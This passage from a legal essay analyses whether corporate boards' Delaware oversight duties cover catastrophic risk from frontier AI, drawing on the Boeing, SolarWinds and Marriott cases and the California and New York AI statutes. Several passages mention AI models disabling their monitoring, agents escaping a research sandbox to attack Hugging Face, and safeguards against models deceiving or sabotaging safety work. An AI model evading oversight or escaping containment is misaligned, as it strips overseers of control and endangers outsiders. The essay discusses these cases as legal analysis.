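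The judges in Blue Bell and Boeing didn't have to decide whether boards must answer for dangers that no law forbids, because in both industries a dangerous product is usually an unlawful one. American food law bans the sale of contaminated food, and Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former chief executive, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the company's listeria outbreak. A plane that isn't safe to fly doesn't meet the legal standard of airworthiness. A board that monitored safety closely at either company would therefore have been monitoring legal compliance too.

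Frontier AI is different because a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking either AI statute. A shareholder can therefore draw useful language and a good analogy from *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, but neither case holds that directors must oversee a grave danger that the law permits. On the most natural reading, the judges wanted boards to monitor safety itself, but they never had to decide whether boards must do so when the law doesn't already require safe products.

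### The missing bolts

Boeing's directors were sued again within a few years. On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, but seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries.

Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. Boeing's workers removed the bolts to open the door plug and replace the rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. None of the workers on the job had experience with door plugs. They closed the plug without a quality inspection and kept no record of removing anything.

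Shareholders sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. They could not repeat the complaint from 2021, because by then the company had an elaborate reporting system. The new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed plane safety at every meeting. The shareholders argued instead that the directors had ignored many red flags in the reports, and listed them over 95 pages of the complaint.

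Zurn had meanwhile joined the Delaware Supreme Court, but she returned to the lower court to hear the case and dismissed it on August 13, 2026. She accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She also worried that the shareholders' theory would punish boards for asking for thorough reports. The alleged warnings failed for several different reasons:

| What the directors heard about | Why it was not a red flag |
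|---|---|
| Inexperienced workers, supplier defects, repairs, and jobs done out of order | These were business risks |
| Notices from the aviation regulator, which shareholders linked to missing records of removed parts | The complaint did not show that the directors knew what the notices concerned |
| Workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete | Managers were working on the problem and kept the directors informed |
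| Debris left in planes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against safety staff | The complaint did not show that any of this contributed to the blowout |

The first row matters most for AI. Inexperienced workers and a supplier's defects contributed heavily to the bolts going missing, and both could obviously endanger passengers. Zurn still classed the reports about them as concerning business risk, so a danger to human life did not turn an operational problem into a legal one, even after the danger had materialised.

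Zurn gave the directors a lot of credit for effort on the warnings that did concern legal compliance. In 2023 managers told the board that attempts to stop workers from wrongly certifying their work had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The managers were still looking for root causes, adding training and simplifying instructions, and Zurn treated this as a problem they were already handling, which did not require the board to intervene.

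The shareholders also accused the board of setting production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. Directors act in bad faith when they knowingly choose to profit from breaking the law, as a 2011 ruling about the coal company Massey Energy illustrates. But the shareholders did not claim that Boeing's targets were themselves illegal, and they described in their complaint how the company had postponed production increases when defects required it.

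Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the Fried Frank partners Yim, Cohen and Weiden think the court returned to an older scepticism about oversight claims, after several years in which judges had let more of them proceed. They add that Boeing was an unusually good case for the defence, since the board had spent years overhauling its safety systems and the blowout caused only minor injuries. The number of injuries isn't part of the legal test, but it probably affects how a judge reads ambiguous facts. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented the defendants, read the decision as confirming the existing distinction between legal compliance and business risk.

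The second Boeing decision doesn't overturn the first. In 2021 the shareholders could argue that the board had no system for overseeing safety, but in 2026 they could only argue that it had responded badly to the information its system provided. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes the core question in both cases as whether the directors had adequately overseen plane safety risks, which suggests that a board like Boeing's still has to monitor safety. Zurn also left the legal test unsettled by quoting both the phrase about a company "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma" and the stricter phrase about obvious "legal violations".

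### Should the duty reach further?

Legal scholars have debated since the financial crisis whether a board's duty to monitor should cover lawful business risks. Eric Pan's *Rethinking the Board's Duty to Monitor* (2011) argued that Delaware should extend the duty to these risks. Lawful risk-taking can ruin shareholders as thoroughly as crime, so it is odd for the law to require directors to watch only for crime.

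In *Operational Risk and the New Caremark Liability for Boards of Directors*, Bird and Magid (2023) think Delaware's judges have already begun moving towards liability for operational risk, which usually means the danger of loss from a company's own people, processes and systems. *Marchand* and the first Boeing case fit their account fairly well. The second Boeing case fits it badly, because untrained workers and botched repairs are very clear examples of operational risk.

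John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon made a third argument in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). They said Allen's point about shareholders spreading their money doesn't work for the largest banks, because the collapse of one drags down the rest of the economy and the shareholder's other investments with it. They favoured tougher liability for the people who run such banks. Allen's point could also fail for a frontier AI developer, because diversification wouldn't protect investors if the company's model helped to start a pandemic.

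Stephen Bainbridge's *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009) gives the main argument against extending the duty to risk management. Bainbridge concedes that the logic of *Caremark* could cover failures of risk management as well as failures of legal compliance, but objects that managing risk and taking risk are so intertwined that a judge can't review how a board managed risk without second-guessing the risks it took. Elizabeth Pollman's *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) offers a different explanation for why the successful claims cluster around illegality. Pollman argues that the duty of good faith has the public purpose of keeping companies within the law, and that oversight liability mostly serves that purpose.

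Much of this depends on whether a judge can check that directors looked at a risk without also judging their response to it. That seems feasible in an extreme case. A judge can see from the minutes that Blue Bell's directors never discussed listeria, and doesn't need to decide how much listeria is acceptable. It gets harder if the board spent twenty minutes a year on the subject, because whether that is enough depends on how serious the danger was. But the bad-faith requirement already excludes most of these intermediate cases. Bainbridge's objection is therefore strong against letting shareholders challenge how a board responded to a lawful risk, and much weaker against requiring boards to have some way of hearing about the worst ones.

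### AI risk without the AI statutes

Congress may still override state AI laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a shareholder may need arguments that don't rely on them. The arguments below are inferences from the decisions above.

The shareholder would have the strongest case against a board that had no oversight system at all. Suppose the directors of a frontier developer had no safety committee, received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities, and never discussed the subject before one of the company's models helped cause a disaster. The shareholder would cite *Marchand* and argue that model safety is as critical to an AI developer as ice cream safety was to Blue Bell. This comparison works well for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose business is largely AI models, but less well for Alphabet or Meta, whose directors could reply that frontier models are one product among many and that advertising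 brings in most of the money.

All of these directors would also reply that Blue Bell and Boeing had safety regulators, while an AI developer in this scenario has none. They would cite *Citigroup* for the principle that business risk is different, and *Clovis* for the view that the heightened duty depends on outside regulation. A judge could accept this without contradicting any earlier decision. But a judge could also conclude that directors who never asked about a danger this large weren't trying to do their job, which is roughly the "extreme hypothetical" that earlier courts had in mind. The shareholder would have a real chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, though the claim would be novel.

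A red-flags claim would be harder. A report that frontier models might escape human control would probably count as a warning of a general risk, which was not enough in the second Boeing case. A memo saying that the company's newest model had disabled its monitoring twice that week would be much more specific. Even then, the shareholder would need the judge to accept that a red flag can warn of a danger that no law forbids. If the judge followed the *TransUnion* wording, the memo would not count as a red flag, because it described no violation of law.

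It would also matter whether the disaster involved misuse or misalignment. Directors sued over misuse would argue that someone else was the wrongdoer and would cite B. Riley, where the court refused to make a board responsible for catching fraud at other companies. The comparison is imperfect because B. Riley had only invested in a business connected to the wrongdoer, whereas an AI developer would have supplied the tool. A misaligned model that escapes the company's control looks more like a defective plane, because the failure lies in the developer's own product.

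Directors who had read the memo about the disabled monitoring, asked for more tests, and then released the model anyway would be in a much stronger position than directors who had ignored it. If no statute applied, a judge would almost certainly treat the release as a business decision and presume that they made it in good faith. Judges are less tolerant of delay when the company is breaking the law. Yim and colleagues contrast the second Boeing case with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank, whose directors responded to warnings that the bank was breaking the law but took a year and a half to end the practice. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick inferred that they had delayed in order to find a replacement for the lost revenue, and allowed the claim of bad faith to proceed.

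## Does a duty to disclose a risk turn the risk into a legal matter?

A shareholder can make a simple argument from SB 53 and the RAISE Act that catastrophic risk is no longer just a business risk. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage the risk and to report to the state when it materialises. On this argument, a board that ignores the risk is neglecting something the law covers.

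On the narrow reading, a duty to disclose a risk does not make the risk itself a legal matter. Suppose a law makes restaurant chains print calorie counts on their menus. A chain that prints false counts breaks the law, and directors who know this and do nothing are ignoring a violation. But if the chain accurately prints "1,800" beside its largest burger, it has complied, and the directors have no legal duty to make the burger smaller. Under this reading, the AI statutes work the same way. Directors must oversee the publishing and reporting, but how much danger to accept from the models remains a business decision.

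The best authority for this view is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), usually known as the SolarWinds case.

### The SolarWinds attack

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needed access to each customer's systems. According to the complaint, Russian hackers got into the environment where SolarWinds built Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in its updates. The code gave the hackers access to the systems of customers who installed the updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and SolarWinds discovered it only in December 2020. The company's share price fell almost 40%.

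The shareholders who sued SolarWinds's directors had good reason to complain. The full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, and for much of that time somebody at the company was using the password "solarwinds123". The board had made two of its committees responsible for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the full board on it. One of them heard a briefing from managers in February 2019, but a follow-up planned for January 2020 never happened.

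Vice Chancellor Glasscock, who had also decided the Goldman Sachs case, agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like this but dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The board had a reporting system, even if it was a "subpar" one, because the committees were real and one had discussed cybersecurity. Nobody alleged that the directors knew about the password. The February briefing described cyberattacks as a general threat and did not ask the board to do anything, so he regarded it as oversight rather than a red flag.

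### A rule about disclosure

The shareholders also argued that the directors had violated positive law. They relied mainly on 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies. According to the guidance, companies must maintain effective procedures for disclosing cybersecurity risks and incidents, and these procedures work best when directors know about the risks.

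Glasscock accepted that the guidance indicated what public companies had to disclose. But he held that it "does not establish positive law with respect to required cybersecurity procedures", and he said the same about managing the risks. The shareholders also cited a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange, where SolarWinds was listed. He did not treat the guide as law because they had not claimed that it was binding.

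An AI developer's directors could reuse this reasoning with few changes, arguing that a law on what to disclose about catastrophic risk does not dictate which safeguards to use.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes with penalties, whereas the SEC had only issued guidance. That difference is important, but it probably doesn't save the shareholder's claim. Glasscock discounted the stock exchange's guide because it wasn't binding, but his objection to the SEC guidance seems to have been about its subject. He accepted that companies had disclosure obligations and pointed out that these were not obligations about security. If Congress had enacted the guidance word for word, SolarWinds would have had a statutory duty to disclose its security weaknesses, such as a poor password, but not to fix them.

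But Glasscock's sentence is short, and he was not considering a statute. A later judge could reasonably read it as only explaining why guidance is not law.

Lawyers who wrote about the case at the time mostly looked to laws about security itself. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues suggest in *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* that a court might treat cybersecurity as a compliance risk if laws governed the company's cybersecurity practices. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Decision on Caremark Liability for Cybersecurity Failure* makes a similar suggestion about companies required by regulation to follow specific practices. It also mentions disclosure rules that the SEC was then proposing as a reason for boards to get regular reports, but it doesn't suggest that those rules would make security a compliance matter.

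The shareholders appealed, and three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a one-paragraph order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), solely for the reasons Glasscock had given. His treatment of the SEC guidance therefore has the support of the state's highest court. But he had declined to decide whether directors can ever be liable for failing to oversee business risk, and the order leaves that question open too.

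### Marriott's late warning

Unlike the SolarWinds shareholders, who had no binding disclosure statute to cite, a shareholder of the hotel company Marriott had dozens. In November 2018 Marriott announced that hackers had been inside the reservation database of Starwood, a hotel group it had bought two years earlier. The hackers had been there since 2014, and the breach exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests.

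The shareholder claimed, among other things, that Marriott had violated the breach-notification laws of 31 states and territories by taking 83 days to tell the people affected. These laws require a company to notify people promptly if someone gains access to their personal data. They are the closest parallel in either case to the AI statutes' incident-reporting rules. A federal court had already allowed consumers to sue Marriott itself under Maryland's and Michigan's laws.

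Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the claim against Marriott's directors in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021). The shareholder had not alleged that anyone told the directors about the notification laws, and directors can't be liable for consciously ignoring a violation they don't know about. The directors had learned about malware in the database in September. But nothing in the complaint suggested that they knew before November 19 that the hackers had reached personal data, and Marriott announced the breach eleven days later.

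Will treated the notification laws as ordinary positive law. If Marriott's directors had knowingly let the company break those laws by keeping quiet, the shareholder would have had a much better claim about the delay. She did not suggest that a duty to report a break-in made the security of the database a legal matter. The shareholder doesn't seem to have argued that it did, so her silence only weakly supports the narrow reading.

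A judge would probably treat New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents the same way, asking whether the directors knew that an incident had happened and that the company was illegally failing to report it. But ignorance of the law would be a less convincing excuse. Marriott's directors could plausibly have been unaware of Michigan's notification law, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies and concern those companies' main product.

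### "Corporate governance must evolve"

One passage in the Marriott decision does help shareholders. Will wrote that as the legal frameworks for cybersecurity advance and the risks become clear, "corporate governance must evolve to address them". She described cybersecurity as increasingly a "central compliance risk" that deserves the board's attention. As evidence that regulators were becoming more active, she cited a California privacy law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the same SEC guidance that Glasscock discounted a year later. A shareholder could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar legal advances, so the boards of AI developers must now oversee catastrophic risk.

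But Will added that growing cyber threats do not lower the high bar for an oversight claim. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock discussed her remark and concluded that a successful claim would probably still require a violation of some law or regulation.

The laws she cited also impose different duties. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with reasonable security measures, and Britain's data regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for violating it. A board overseeing GDPR compliance therefore has to ask how good the company's security is. A law that only requires companies to describe their security doesn't raise that question in the same way. Will's remark is good authority that boards must keep up with new legal duties, but it doesn't establish which duties a particular statute contains.

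The claim against Marriott's directors failed despite the GDPR fine, because the shareholder had no specific facts showing that they knowingly allowed the violation. In 2017, managers had told the board that Starwood's systems lacked some protections and that repairs were under way. Vice Chancellor Will thought the repairs were probably too slow, but she saw them as a flawed effort rather than a deliberate failure to act.

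She also refused to treat the payment card industry's security standards as positive law, because card companies impose them by contract. Voluntary AI safety standards would presumably not count as positive law on their own either.

### When somebody else commits the crime

Both judges had another reason to doubt these claims. Will wrote that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator", and Glasscock said the same of SolarWinds.

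Glasscock connected this to a rule that shareholders must show a sufficient link between the company's disaster and what its board did or failed to do. The link is easier to see when the company itself breaks the law. He described the contamination at Blue Bell as within the directors' control, at least in theory, unlike hackers working for another country. He was unsure whether an attack by outside criminals could ever create that link, but he didn't have to decide.

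How much this would help an AI developer's directors depends on what went wrong.

The Marriott decision would help directors most if criminals broke into the developer's network, copied the weights of an unreleased model, and used the model to attack hospitals, because the developer would be the victim of a theft, much as Marriott was.

Misuse by a customer is a harder comparison. A customer might pay for access to a model and get its help in designing a pathogen. The developer is then the supplier of the tool. It would be strange to call the developer the victim, because nobody has broken into its systems or stolen anything from it, and the people who die are outsiders. But it isn't the perpetrator either, at least if it didn't know what the customer was doing.

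The hackers used SolarWinds' own product to get into its customers' systems, and those customers suffered much of the harm, yet Glasscock still treated the company as a victim. So a shareholder of an AI developer can't distinguish their case from SolarWinds merely by pointing out that the developer's product hurt other people.

The shareholder could answer that Orion became dangerous only after the hackers corrupted it, while the model that helped design the pathogen was working much as its developer had built it. Developers also decide who gets access to a model, which requests it refuses and how closely they monitor its use. These decisions make the link between the board and the disaster much stronger than it was in the SolarWinds case.

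Even a stronger link doesn't show that the developer broke a law. But some companies have a legal duty to guard against other people's crimes. The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen had to watch for suspicious opioid orders, so if it ignored them, it was breaking the law itself. Glasscock allowed for such duties when he wrote that how much effort a company should spend on preventing outsiders' crimes is a question of business risk "absent statutory or regulatory obligations".

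If a statute required AI developers to stop customers from making biological weapons, directors could not defend themselves by saying that the customer was the criminal. The disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require a developer to describe its safeguards against misuse. A developer with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately.

When a misaligned model causes the harm, there is no outside criminal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came out of OpenAI's own research environment. A model can't be guilty of a crime, which is why both statutes refer to conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. The developer's position is much closer to Blue Bell's than to Marriott's, because the company chose to train the model, decided how to test and monitor it, and kept it running. Directors could object that a model that evades its developer's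 control is, by definition, outside the board's control as well, but the company still made those decisions.

The argument about third parties is therefore strong for stolen weights, weaker for misuse and nearly useless for misalignment. The AI statutes do not make this distinction. The California Legislature named "malicious uses and malfunctions" together as sources of catastrophic risk, and developers have the same publishing and reporting duties for both. A shareholder who overcame the third-party problem in a misalignment case would still need to find a legal duty that the developer had broken.

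### The limits that lawmakers removed

Supporters of the narrow reading can also point to the provisions that lawmakers removed. Both states considered limits on the risk itself, but neither final law contains one. In New York, the State Senate's 2026 amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

The final law omits the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the negotiations, that Hochul's rewrite also dropped a requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. A legislator might think a ban on dangerous releases too drastic and still want developers to take reasonable precautions, so dropping both suggests that the final law was not meant to impose a general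 duty of reasonable safety.

A Delaware judge would probably be reluctant to hold that the RAISE Act makes all catastrophic risk a compliance matter. That ruling would let shareholders use directors' duties to enforce a limit that New York's legislators declined to let their own attorney general enforce.

A shareholder has two reasonable replies. First, lawmakers can delete a provision without rejecting its aim, and Hochul's stated objection was that the original obligations weren't specific enough. Second, the New York and California legislatures were deciding what AI developers must do, not what directors of Delaware corporations must monitor.

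SB 53 offers some support for the second reply. Under one clause, its duties are "cumulative" with duties under other law and don't relieve anyone of them, so a developer can't treat the missing limit as permission to take any risk. If Delaware law independently required boards to oversee grave dangers, SB 53 would not displace that duty. But the clause only preserves duties that exist elsewhere. The narrow reading relies on the statutes only for the point that they themselves add no general limit on risk, and the deletions remain good evidence of that.

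### Reading the statutes generously

A shareholder could also rely on SB 53's instruction that courts interpret it liberally. The most useful finding for this argument is one in which the California Legislature mentioned AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk, "which this act aims to address". It is more useful here than the finding about "due care". A shareholder could argue that the act aims to reduce the danger as well as publicise it, so a liberal reading should make boards responsible for the danger.

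Liberal interpretation works best when a statute's wording is ambiguous. A developer might claim, for example, that a long internal memo on a model's hacking ability was not an "assessment of catastrophic risk", and that it therefore had no summary to send to the state. A judge required to interpret the law liberally could easily reject that claim. The disclosure provisions contain no similar wording about how safe a model must be, so a judge would have to invent the standard before applying it. According to the findings, disclosure is supposed to address the risk because incident reports let the government monitor and respond to threats, and transparency makes developers more accountable.

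The "due care" finding can't supply the missing standard, because it creates no duty. The legislature used "shall" in its commands, but in this finding it wrote only that safety "will depend in part" on due care.

Even if a judge found the generous reading persuasive, the shareholder would still have to prove bad faith. It is hard to show that directors knowingly disregarded a duty that depends on a debatable interpretation no court has adopted. Caremark's directors benefited from legal advice that the company's contracts were lawful. An AI developer's directors could similarly show that their lawyers had read the statutes as disclosure laws, which is how many law firms describe them. A shareholder would have a stronger case once a court or regulator had clearly adopted the generous reading, because directors who ignored it after that would be doing so knowingly.

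### If the statutes stopped at disclosure

If SB 53 and the RAISE Act contained only duties to publish documents, report to the state and avoid false statements, the narrow reading would very probably be right about what they added to directors' duties. No Delaware court has ruled on statutes like these, but this inference follows closely from the SolarWinds and Marriott decisions.

Directors would have to make a good faith effort to see that the company met its disclosure duties. If they learned that managers were hiding a critical safety incident from the state, and they left it hidden, a shareholder could bring a strong red-flags claim. But if they learned that a new model was alarmingly good at designing pathogens, made sure the company disclosed this accurately in its transparency report, and approved the release, a shareholder could not show that they had ignored a violation of the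 AI statutes.

The shareholder could still claim that this was an extreme failure to oversee business risk, though that claim is untested. It doesn't depend on the AI statutes, and a duty to disclose the danger would do little to strengthen it.

The frontier AI disclosure laws also require a large frontier developer to do what its published framework says it will do. Neither SolarWinds nor Marriott had that duty under the laws in those cases.

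## What changes when the law makes a company obey its own safety framework?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework, so the state can enforce what began as company policy. On the intermediate reading, the board must then oversee the company's compliance with that framework.

### From a promise to a violation

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, it won't release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its filters. The next model is that capable, and the testers get past the filters in an afternoon. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive asks the board to approve the release anyway. The directors read the test results and agree.

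Without the AI statutes, a judge would probably treat this as a business decision, however alarming. With them, a shareholder can reason as follows:

1. The developer promised in its framework to hold the model back until the filters passed.
2. The statute requires the developer to comply with its framework.
3. The release breaks the promise and therefore the statute, even if the developer publishes the test results and nobody gets hurt.
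4. The directors knew about the promise and the failed test, so they knowingly let the company break the law.

The last step relies on the settled rule that directors have no discretion to make a company act unlawfully.

These directors made an unlawful decision, which is a different wrong from poor oversight. A Caremark claim would fit better if managers had released the model on their own, and the directors had received a report of the failed test a week later but left the model on sale for months. That report would be a warning of illegality, so it could count as a red flag even under the strict wording in the TransUnion case.

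The directors can't tell whether the company has kept this promise without asking whether the filters work. If the company had promised only to publish the results, they would just need to check that it had done so. A commitment to control a danger therefore brings the danger itself within the board's duty to oversee legal compliance.

Directors might object that a company's own policy isn't positive law, but an AI developer's shareholder would be relying on the statute that requires the developer to follow the policy it wrote. In the Marriott case, the payment card industry's standards didn't count as positive law. A company's promise to itself would look even weaker than those standards if no statute required the company to keep it.

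*Clovis* is probably the closest Delaware precedent. A drug company ordinarily drafts the protocol for its own clinical trial, and federal regulations then hold the company to it. Vice Chancellor Slights treated the alleged departures from Clovis's protocol as a problem of legal compliance. The comparison is imperfect because miscounting patients could also have misled regulators and investors about the drug. No Delaware court has applied this reasoning to an AI framework, but doing so would extend existing law much less than the broad reading would.

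The shareholder would still have to show that the directors knew about the promise and the breach. Ignorance of the law helped Marriott's directors, but it would be a poor excuse at a company that had publicly explained the duty. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that developers would have to be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties".

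### Which promises the law enforces

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two sets of safety commitments and treat only one as the framework that California's SB 53 requires. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with the law and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its SB 53 framework and aims to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company kept its older Preparedness Framework to set out its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

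A company may not be able to determine which of its safety policies are legally binding just by labeling one of them its framework. Both statutes define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policies seem to fit that description. A developer could reply that the law requires it to comply with "a" framework, and that it has publicly identified which one.

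Anthropic would have a stronger version of this reply than OpenAI. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says that it doesn't use "catastrophic risk" there in SB 53's sense, and that it addresses the statute in separate documents. OpenAI links its two documents more closely. It wrote that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and in the binding one it refers readers to an appendix of the other for details of how it makes deployment decisions. A shareholder could argue that this appendix, at least, is part of the binding framework.

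### What a breach would look like

How far the duty reaches depends on how the framework is worded. The table sorts clauses from OpenAI's binding framework and, for comparison, from Anthropic's voluntary policy. Breaking one of Anthropic's clauses probably wouldn't violate either statute unless a court decided that the policy was also a statutory framework.

| Type of clause | What the developer wrote | What a breach would look like |
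|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI puts every covered model through a set of evaluations before deployment | OpenAI deploys a model without running them |
| Firm | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough | OpenAI's own reviewers find the risk unacceptable, and the company deploys the model unchanged |
| Firm | Anthropic will keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" | Anthropic switches to weaker filters to cut costs |
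| Discretionary | OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts | Almost nothing, since OpenAI may also choose not to |
| Discretionary | OpenAI uses "appropriate" safety mitigations | OpenAI uses none for a model that it has itself judged dangerous |
| Description | OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by their capacity to escape control, and calls most of this system exploratory | OpenAI abandons the tiers without publishing a change |
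| Description | Anthropic expects its models to keep meeting its industry-wide safety recommendations, but gives no guarantee | Missing the recommendations would not be a breach |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an AI evaluation group's comparison of twelve developers, includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework along with the other two companies' policies. In Version 3.0, from September 2025, DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before launching a model that had reached one of its "critical capability levels". DeepMind would break a firm commitment if it launched such a model without a review, but probably not if its review reached a foolishly optimistic conclusion.

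OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk has the same weakness, because OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable. It judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly by test results and partly by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the company's reviewers honestly conclude that a model is safe enough, the company has kept its commitment, even if most outside experts strongly disagree.

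Commitments about procedure are easier to enforce. OpenAI, for example, undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable developments might undermine that conclusion. A judge can see that this documentation is missing without knowing any virology. A shareholder may therefore have a better chance of winning a case over missing documentation than one over a dangerous model that the company documented, even though the law is meant to address catastrophes.

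Companies also make firmer promises about misuse than about misalignment. Anthropic names specific safeguards against people who would use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, its own plan is mostly to report in detail on their abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring. OpenAI likewise describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI systems that improve themselves. The intermediate reading therefore seems to cover misuse more fully than misalignment. In a misuse case, directors' best defence is that an outsider committed the crime, but this would lose much of its force if the company had promised a safeguard against that crime and failed to provide it.

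### When a description becomes a promise

Most of a framework describes, in the present tense, what a company does. OpenAI, for example, presents its framework as a record of its "current" processes. Its directors could argue that describing a current practice doesn't commit the company to continuing it.

The wording of the statutes counts against this argument. California requires each framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and in the same sentence requires the developer to comply with the framework. If descriptions could never bind, a developer could cover all ten topics and have nothing to comply with. A developer that quietly stopped a practice described in its framework would therefore have either broken the framework or changed it without publishing the change. An unpublished change would also be a violation if it was material.

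One such description bears on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's May framework listed among its security measures that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment that limits their outgoing connections. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet anyway. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI tested them in a flawed environment and that, in the preceding weeks, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

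It isn't clear that OpenAI broke its framework. The company can argue that it promised a sandbox, had one, and never promised that no model would get out. The sandbox clause also appears under a heading about insider threats, such as disgruntled employees. OpenAI applies its risk assessment and mitigation processes to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. That limit could help the company, though breaking out of a sandbox is a fairly good example of getting around oversight.

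The answer depends on facts the lawsuit may reveal, such as how the environment restricted connections and who knew when the restrictions failed.

A shareholder would also need to show that the warning signs reached the board. If only an engineer received them, OpenAI may have broken its framework without any director acting in bad faith. Under the intermediate reading, directors who had heard that agents were escaping week after week and did nothing would face a serious risk of liability.

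### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation of a framework breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

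The commitments at issue came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), because the company had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. The older framework required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model it rated "high" risk, according to Fortune (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that rating for cybersecurity.

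Nobody disputed that OpenAI had adopted some safeguards. The company wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as high risk and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put separate safeguards against misalignment in place before release. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

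OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring them only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

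Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

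California has taken no public action over the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's later subpoena and lawsuit arose from the Hugging Face attack. But in September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentioned broader monitoring of whether AI companies comply with state law.

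OpenAI's position would be more persuasive if it had published its reading of the clause before relying on it. If a developer could excuse any breach by reinterpreting a promise on launch day, the compliance duty would constrain it very little. A judge would probably ask whether the company's reading of the words was reasonable and whether anyone had read them that way earlier.

Even if the Midas Project was right, a shareholder suing OpenAI's directors over the release would have a weak case. The directors could say that the company's safety experts had examined the model and found that the extra safeguards didn't apply. That reading of the framework may have been wrong, but relying on expert advice about an unclear clause is not bad faith. The directors would have less of an excuse next time, because the company now knows where the clause is ambiguous.

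### Changing the promise

A developer can also withdraw a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Neither statute sets a standard for the justification, so it would apparently be enough to say that competitors don't do what the developer had promised.

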